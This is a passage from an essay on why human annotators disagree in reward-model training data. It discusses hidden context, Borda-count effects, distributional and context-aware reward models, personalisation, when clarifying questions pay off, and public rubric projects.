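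Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that idealising a person produces too many ideal selves to give one definite answer. If so, full information might not settle what even one person would prefer, so there is little reason to expect it to make everyone agree.

These objections matter less for modest uses of the idea. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments concern knowing everything, and might not apply to an account limited to what a person can know. *Against utilitarianism* suggests dropping the requirement that the informed self never make a mistake. An annotation project needs much less than either account requires, because annotators can learn a few facts about a patient without living the patient's life. But the strong thesis depends on what would happen with full information, and that limit may not exist.

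### Blunt or gentle medical advice

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that a blood test found raised liver enzymes and that he has a few drinks most evenings. One answer bluntly tells him that he is probably damaging his liver and must stop drinking and see a doctor this week. The other gently explains that raised enzymes are common and have several causes, and suggests drinking less and making an appointment. Two annotators compare the answers. Ruth prefers the gentle one, and Martin prefers the blunt one.

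At first they know nothing else about the patient. Ruth pictures a frightened man who will avoid doctors if he feels scolded. Martin pictures someone who has ignored warnings for years. Their votes could come from these guesses, from different values, or from both.

They then learn that the patient is anxious and has ignored two letters asking him to come in. They also see the results of an invented trial with patients like him:

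| | Blunt answer | Gentle answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patient sees a doctor within a month | 80% | 70% |
| Patient is badly distressed for several days | 50% | 10% |

With these facts, Ruth and Martin are judging one real patient instead of two imagined ones. If they had started with different estimates of how he would react, they should now agree. Where the trial left room for doubt, they could learn from each other's estimates, as Aumann's theorem describes.

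Whether they now choose the same answer depends on how much distress matters to them compared with a visit to the doctor. Let w be the weight a person gives to a case of distress, where a visit has a weight of 1. The blunt answer increases the chance of a visit by 0.10 and the chance of distress by 0.40, so its advantage is

0.10 − 0.40w

The blunt answer is better for anyone whose w is below 0.25. If Martin's w is 0.1, the blunt answer is better for him by 0.06. If Ruth's w is 0.5, it is worse for her by 0.10. They disagree even though they have the same facts and neither has made an error.

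Ruth and Martin could have agreed, with the same values, if the facts had been different. If the blunt answer had increased the chance of a visit by 30 percentage points, both would have chosen it. If it had added only 2 points, both would have chosen the gentle answer. With distress 40 points more likely, they disagree only when the blunt answer adds between 4 and 20 points to the chance of a visit. The facts about an item can therefore lead annotators with different values to agree, but these two will disagree again when another patient falls within that range.

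Next, they agree on a rule to choose whichever answer is more likely to get the patient to a doctor. Both now choose the blunt answer, though Ruth still thinks the gentle one is better. A vaguer rule, such as "be honest and compassionate", wouldn't even make their labels agree, since each could claim to be following it.

Finally, they set the rule aside and state their values. This may uncover a factual dispute they had missed. Ruth might say that frightened patients lie to their doctors about drinking, which evidence could confirm or refute. Stating their values might also show that her weight of 0.5 isn't stable. If she chooses as though w were 0.5 but says 0.2 when asked, she may be constructing her preference as she goes along, like the gamblers who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

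Stated values can also be ambiguous. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, others expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. When two researchers independently sorted a sample of the descriptions by value, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.49. If Ruth and Martin both said they valued honesty, they might still have to work out whether a gentle answer that leaves out the likely cause counts as honest.

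They might also ask what the patient himself would want if he were fully informed. If he would want the blunt answer, Ruth could accept it, provided she thinks his wishes should decide the matter. But the view that his wishes should decide is also a value, and Martin might refuse to soften the advice even if the patient would have wanted him to. Sobel's objection might apply here too. A version of the patient who remembered a week of terror could want the gentle answer, while one who remembered liver failure could want the blunt one.

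Suppose none of this changes Ruth's or Martin's mind. Each can now explain the other's vote and predict how the other will vote on the next patient, but they still want different answers for this patient.

### Whether value differences are aleatoric

If half of all annotators share Ruth's values and half share Martin's, a model that is given only the request, the facts and the two answers can do no better than predict a 50/50 split. More votes on the same pair won't change that, so this uncertainty is aleatoric by the usual formulas.

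But if the model also knows each annotator's w, it can predict every vote correctly, with no variance left to attribute to chance. Real annotators would be less predictable because they contradict themselves, but that inconsistency is separate from any difference in values. Value differences are therefore not aleatoric in the strict sense, because more information would remove the uncertainty they create about votes.

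But that information is about the annotators, and giving it to the model doesn't make them agree more often. Two annotators picked at random disagree about the liver patient half the time, whether or not anyone can predict their votes. More facts about the patient wouldn't help either, because the annotators already have them all. The strong thesis rests on confusing an observer's uncertainty about a vote with a conflict between two voters. "Epistemic" and "aleatoric" describe kinds of uncertainty, so neither applies to a disagreement between people like Ruth and Martin, who know all the facts and know what they want.

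## What would change if preference variance were treated as reducible

Before training a reward model, a developer has to make an assumption about why annotators disagree. Developers usually assume the cause is noise, but two papers that state this assumption explicitly attribute the noise to different sources.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, point out that preferences differ between people and that one person's preferences shift with mood and context. They class both kinds of variation as aleatoric uncertainty. For each answer, their model predicts a mean and a standard deviation on several qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and they sum the variances to get the aleatoric uncertainty. They also train three copies of the model from different random starting points, and treat large gaps between the copies' scores as epistemic uncertainty.

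*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, assumes that every answer has one true score. On this assumption, annotators disagree only because each vote is a random draw, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. More data would remove all uncertainty about the scores, but the next vote would still be random.

The two assumptions can give different scores for the same votes. If each answer has one true score, a 60/40 split means a gap of 0.41 between the two answers' scores. If each answer's score also varies with a standard deviation of 2, the average gap has to be about 0.8 to produce the same split.

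A developer who makes the first assumption would buy more labels for answers with imprecise scores and stop once the scores were precise, even if annotators were still evenly split. Lou and colleagues recommend discarding or penalising answers with very uncertain scores, whichever kind of uncertainty is responsible. Neither approach would reveal that the coffee question left out the asker's health.

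It is also unclear how much Lou and colleagues' model learns about disagreement. Their best version scored 0.9 and 1.6 percentage points higher on a standard benchmark than otherwise identical models that don't predict a spread. But its training loss is the squared difference between the human rating R and a score drawn at random from a predicted distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. This loss averages (μ − R)² + s², which always falls as s shrinks, however much the annotators disagreed. A second version, trained to fit the spread of ratings directly, did slightly worse than the models that don't predict one.

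### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses what standard training does when the model's input lacks something that affects the votes. It represents the value of an answer a as u(a, z), where z is hidden context such as the asker's health, the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator followed or a momentary slip.

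The probability that A beats B is the share of contexts z in which u(A, z) exceeds u(B, z), with ties counting as half. The size of the difference doesn't affect this probability, so a slight preference counts as much as an urgent need.

In the coffee question, 60% of askers are healthy and 40% have hypertension. Answer A emphasizes the benefits of coffee's antioxidants, and answer B opens with a warning about blood pressure.

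| Asker | Share | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 60% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Has hypertension | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.94 |

If annotators imagine the two kinds of asker in these proportions and vote accordingly, A gets 60% of the votes and the higher score. But B is worth much more on average, because the warning barely bothers healthy people and A is useless to everyone else.

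Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general result about such cases. They assume unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally likely to appear, and a model that can give any answer any score. Standard training then ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b)

Here n is the number of answers and p(a, b) is the probability that a beats b. An answer compared with itself counts as one half, so A has a Borda count of 0.55 and B has 0.45.

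Under this rule, the ranking of A and B can depend on which other answers are in the dataset. If the dataset also includes a vague answer, C, worth 0.5 to healthy askers and 0.3 to those with hypertension, healthy askers rank the answers A, B, C, and those with hypertension rank them B, C, A. B's count rises to 0.63 and A's to only 0.57, so B wins, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed.

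Annotators can also exploit the rule. If those who prefer A falsely rank C above B, B's count falls to 0.43 and A wins again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this may give annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem. If A were worth 0.99 to people with hypertension instead of 0, they would still vote for B, so every vote would stay the same. But A's average value would be 0.996, making it the better choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the average values from comparisons alone.

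Hidden context doesn't distort the ranking if it adds an independent random amount to each answer's value, drawn from the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. The Borda count then puts the answers in the same order as their average value does. Momentary slips may roughly fit that description, but the asker's health doesn't, because hypertension makes one answer worse and the other better. A developer who treats slips as noise therefore takes little risk, but treating health as noise may lead them to choose the wrong answer.

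Maximising average value also has dangers, because it gives people with extreme preferences a lot of influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge this, though their main example shows the opposite risk. In it, most users of a college admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but could leave poorer students unaware of how to pay for college.

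### Predicting a spread of scores

Their remedy is to predict a distribution of values for each answer. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and calculates the probability that A beats B as

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version predicts the probability of each of several evenly spaced values. Unlike the gaps between Lou and colleagues' three copies, this spread needn't shrink as data accumulate, because it is meant to represent hidden context and not a shortage of labels.

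Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which half the comparisons asked which answer was more helpful and half asked which was less harmful. They hid this difference from the model and measured its effect with r², the share of variance in value that the model could predict from the request and the answer. With both kinds of comparison mixed, r² was 0.53 for the first version and 0.41 for the second. With only one kind, it was 0.77 to 0.89 for the first and 0.53 to 0.63 for the second.

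The method clearly detected the mixture, but r² doesn't measure how much disagreement comes from missing facts. The two versions gave very different figures for the same data, and careless clicking would also lower r².

The researchers then used the spread to make the model cautious. They took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help and counted how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one.

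| Model trained on both kinds of comparison | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, using the average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced values, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced values, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious models scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted values, so an answer that was helpful by one standard and harmful by the other got a low score. Models that predicted a spread of values but used only the average did worse than standard training, so the gain came from avoiding contested answers. That approach suits safety better than a disagreement about antioxidants.

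Recording which question each annotator answered would have fully revealed this hidden context. Distributional models are more useful when nobody kept that record, or when annotators read the same instructions differently. Even then, the formula above treats the two answers' values as independent, although the same hidden fact often affects both. As *Diverging Preferences* also found, these models are better than standard ones at identifying pairs on which annotators disagree, but they don't reveal the reason for the disagreement.

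### Giving the model the context

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, object that predicting a spread doesn't settle which answer to give. If A is better for half of all users and B for the other half, a distributional model can report that both values vary a lot, but it cannot decide which user should get which answer. They propose to identify the context first and then judge the answers given that context.

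They show that the error of this method has two possible sources. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two answers and Δ̂ the model's estimate. If the true context is c and the model guesses ĉ, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it knew the true context. The second is the change in its estimate caused by guessing the wrong context. For example, B might be 2 points better for someone with hypertension. The model would estimate a difference of 1.5 if told about the hypertension, but it guesses that the asker is healthy and estimates −0.5. The total error is 2.5 points, of which 0.5 comes from judging the answers badly and 2 from the wrong guess. A developer with these figures should pay to learn about the asker before buying more votes.

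The context could also be so specific that it gives away the answer, such as "the preferred response is B". Judging the responses would then be trivial, but finding the right context would be as hard as the original problem. A useful context has to settle many comparisons, as a user's profile might.

To test whether models can use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. In one, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better answer covers nutrition and history if the essay is for a nutrition class, and the restaurant industry if it is for a business competition. Some examples state the criterion directly, and others describe only the situation behind the request. Without any context, every model scored about 50%, as the design ensures.

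| Judge | Given the criterion | Given the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on reversals | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People, on 100 examples | 97% | 95% |

The models were worse at working out what a situation implied than at applying a stated criterion, but training closed most of the gap. Because every example was designed so that context settles it, these results show that models can learn to use context, but not that missing context causes most human disagreement.

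Pitis and colleagues ran a harder test on 1,000 real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. They had GPT-4 guess a context for each comparison. The guesses raised the models' accuracy by 1 to 8 percentage points, and by only 1 point for the model trained on reversals. That model reached 91% when GPT-4 saw the user's vote before describing the context, but such a description may just restate the vote. The small gains when GPT-4 didn't see the vote could mean that it guessed badly or that context mattered less for these votes.

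The models also did not always use the context they were given. Without added instructions, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the original voter on 72% of the Chatbot Arena pairs. When told to prefer bad answers, it still agreed on 39%, whereas a complete reversal would have given 28%. One reward model's agreement fell only from 77% to 72%. Newer models probably follow such instructions better, but a developer who adds context should still check that the reward model uses it.

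Much of the later work records the context as a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to one request. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, criticises overall scores for combining many qualities into one number with no stated reason. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses rubrics to train models and recommends giving more weight to important criteria, such as factual accuracy. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds new criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers. Some of these reward evidence, and others penalise answers that list everything to score well.

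A rubric can remove disagreement about the standard, but only if its author knows who is asking. *Rubrics as Rewards* recommends that people be able to check each criterion without outside context. The criterion "Warns about blood pressure" can be checked this way, but whether it belongs in the rubric for the coffee question depends on the asker's health.

### Personalised models

A developer can also train a model to predict what each individual prefers. Pitis and colleagues tried this with five invented user profiles. GPT-4 Turbo made choices for each profile, then inferred a description of the user from some of those choices. On average, their model predicted 53% of a user's other choices without a description, 64% with a description inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32 choices, and 80% with the original profile. These users were perfectly stable characters, so real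 people would be harder to predict. But the value profiles that Sorensen and colleagues inferred from real people's ratings also predicted some of those people's other ratings.

Personalising suits differences in taste and values, where the best answer to a request depends on who is asking. It works less well when annotators and users are different people. If an annotator always pictures a beginner, a personalised model will learn that this annotator likes simple explanations. If the annotator later asks the chatbot about their own profession, it will explain basics they already know. To avoid this, the developer would have to record who the annotator had in mind and keep that separate from the annotator's own tastes.

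One person may also want different things at different times. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguish between what an AI system should do by default and what it should do on request. For example, someone might want a chatbot to avoid acting like a friend unless asked to. In a comparison without that context, they could prefer either response, and a personalised model might average the two preferences into a chatbot that is always slightly friendly.

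The three approaches can work together. A distributional model could identify requests where the value of an answer varies a lot, a conditional model could use any known facts about the asker, and personalisation could handle the stable differences that remain. None of them resolves conflicts between people who want incompatible things from the same default.

### When information is worth buying

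Even if a disagreement is reducible, reducing it may cost more than it is worth. Decision theory offers a rule for this. Take the expected value of choosing the best answer after learning z, then subtract the value of the best single answer and the cost of finding out:

Net gain = E_z[max_a u(a, z)] − max_a E_z[u(a, z)] − cost

Suppose half the people who ask a chatbot to explain inflation want two sentences for a child and half want an economist's account. The right kind of answer scores 1 and the wrong kind scores 0. A chatbot that always gives the same kind averages 0.5. One that first asks who the explanation is for can always give the right kind, so it scores 0.9 after subtracting 0.1 for the user's time.

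A 50/50 split could also come from within-person inconsistency. Each user might like either answer, depending on the moment, and nothing they could say beforehand would predict which. Asking a question would then gain nothing, and the penalty for asking would lower the average from 0.5 to 0.4. The votes look the same whether the split comes from inconsistency or missing context, so a standard reward model gives the two answers equal scores in both cases. A developer could distinguish the cases by giving annotators the missing fact, or by checking whether they repeat their choices.

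With needs as simple as these, asking is worthwhile only if the share of people with the less common need is greater than the value lost by asking. If asking reduces an answer's value by 0.1, a chatbot shouldn't question everybody to help 5% of users. It may also be able to cover both needs in one answer. If an explanation with a simple opening and a detailed second half were worth 0.85 to everyone, asking would add only 0.05.

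The coffee example shows why the benefit of asking a question must be measured against the best single answer. Knowing each asker's health would let the chatbot score 1 on average, but giving everyone answer B already scores 0.94. If asking lowers the score by 0.1, it is a mistake. A developer with a standard reward model would have chosen A, which scores 0.60, and would think the question worth asking. Switching the default to B provides most of that apparent benefit without the question. To discover this, the developer needs to know how bad the wrong answer would be for each kind of asker, which can't be determined from votes alone. Annotators could estimate it if the form included a question about it.

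The same rule applies to extra labels. Suppose a developer knows that 60% of users prefer one of two answers, but not which one. A random choice satisfies 50% of users on average. Following a single label raises this to 52%, and unlimited labels raise it to 60%. That is a small improvement compared with learning each user's need, but the developer pays for labels once, while every user has to answer a clarifying question. For a request that 10,000 people will make, even one label would satisfy 200 more of them on average than a random choice.

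Better guidelines also need to be written only once, but higher agreement doesn't measure their value. A rule to assume that everyone asking about inflation has a child would make annotators agree perfectly, yet half of the users would still get the wrong answer. The rule would help only if it gave annotators accurate information about users' needs, or if the decision was the developer's to make, as with a safety policy.

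Annotators' written reasons help a developer decide which of these remedies to use. If annotators who voted opposite ways describe different askers, the developer should add context to the request or have the chatbot ask for it. If they read a rule differently, the developer should add a sentence to clarify it. If they describe the same asker and the same rule but weigh kindness and candour differently, the developer can measure the split with more labels, but none of these remedies will end it. Collecting reasons for a hundred disputed pairs would cost far less than rewriting every request in the dataset.

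People may invent reasons to justify a choice they have already made. Testing whether the reasons apply to new answers is one way to check. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), which tries to learn experts' criteria from their comments, first has a model pick the general criteria that apply to a request and rewrite them for it, without being given any answer. If criteria produced this way predict an annotator's votes on new answers, they do more than restate the annotator's earlier votes.

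### The perspectivist objection

Perspectivists have good reason to distrust a search for reducible disagreement, because the people told that they lack information will often be the minority. Fleisig and colleagues cite interviews by Kapania and colleagues in which machine-learning practitioners saw annotator diversity as variability to correct, and could not distinguish minority opinions from failures to follow instructions. They also cite evidence that aggregated labels agree disproportionately with white annotators. Training and discussion could produce the same result as a majority vote while appearing to have persuaded everyone.

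Sometimes the minority has the missing context. Davani and colleagues describe a study of tweets about gangs in which annotators from the communities discussed drew on their own experience and labeled the tweets differently than graduate students did. Such annotators are rare on crowd-work platforms, so a majority vote would usually overrule them. A developer who treated their labels as errors and changed them to match everyone else's would remove information from the dataset.

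Context can explain disagreement without removing it. Fleisig and colleagues describe Venezuelan workers whose image labels looked like errors but differed because some English words and their Spanish equivalents cover slightly different sets of objects. Recording each worker's language would explain the disagreement without changing any labels.

Treating variance as noise is hardly safer for minorities, because developers average noise away or filter it out. Looking for a cause at least gives a minority label a chance of being kept. Disagreement can then fall because the majority learns something, as when community members explain what a phrase means and the graduate students change their labels.

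This reply answers only part of the objection, because someone still decides which facts annotators see and whose rule they apply. Developers could reduce the danger by keeping the original labels alongside the revised ones and reporting which group changed its labels. If minority annotators nearly always shift their labels towards the majority's, whatever the topic, social pressure or one-sided context is a more likely explanation than ignorance.

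### Asking the public for reasons

Some recent projects collect the reasons behind people's preferences on a larger scale. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four chatbot answers to each of up to 20 requests. The requests were chosen because people might reasonably disagree about them. Participants also explained their rankings and rated criteria that others had written, and they could add their own criteria.

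The company then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This figure partly reflects the model's own leanings, because its earlier training included data on human preferences and the Spec leaves room for interpretation. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

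OpenAI sorted the changes suggested by participants' responses into clarifications, where the existing principles already supported what participants wanted but were loosely worded, and changes of principle, where the existing principles did not support it. This closely matches the difference between an unclear standard and a value difference. OpenAI was less likely to adopt a change if the affected rule stood higher in its hierarchy of instructions. The researchers never asked participants whether the proposals reflected their views. They also acknowledge that participants judged each case without weighing wider trade-offs, and call for methods that provide more context and more time to deliberate. *Our approach to the Model Spec* later listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in.

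In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the criteria from this project into public rubrics. The full version has about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, and many of them conflict. For a request about whether universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion is about giving both sides so that users can decide, and another is about taking a clear stance. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

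They tested the rubrics with 982 people, about 300 of them new to the project, on new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores, the one with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual votes. The scores ordered about 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking, compared with 50% by chance. One of the three answers to each request had been rewritten to satisfy the rubric, so the test partly measured whether people liked that rewriting. Still, the full and core versions performed almost identically, so dropping the conflicting criteria hardly affected how well the scores predicted majority opinion. A developer who looked only at such tests would see no reason to keep minority views.

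The scoring method also hides some conflicts. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and the full version uses the average. If half the participants rated "take a clear stance" 8 and half rated it −8, the average would be zero and the criterion would not affect the score. The criteria that divide people most evenly therefore count least. Hitzig and colleagues published the individual data and encourage others to try different weights or separate scores for subgroups, which would make these conflicts visible.

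These rubrics record what people want from an answer but not who they imagined was asking. In one request, a parent wants help explaining the family's beliefs about homosexuality to a child, but doesn't say what those beliefs are or how old the child is. Participants who pictured a conservative religious parent may have wanted something different from those who pictured a parent whose child had just come out. A few more facts might lead some of them to agree. Others would still disagree about whether a chatbot should help a parent teach a belief that they themselves consider harmful. The core rubric asks for an answer that avoids personal opinions and affirms that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones, a combination that many conservative parents would not regard as neutral.

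Having participants describe the parent on the form before they saw any answers could have separated these cases. *Practitioner Voices Summit* (2026) describes a workshop that came closer to this. Teachers writing personal rubrics for AI tools had to consider each rubric's purpose and audience, and the organisers told them not to hide their own values. They then compared drafts with a partner and revised them. This takes much longer than choosing the better of two answers, but a developer could learn from a few dozen such rubrics which facts to add to thousands of ordinary comparisons.
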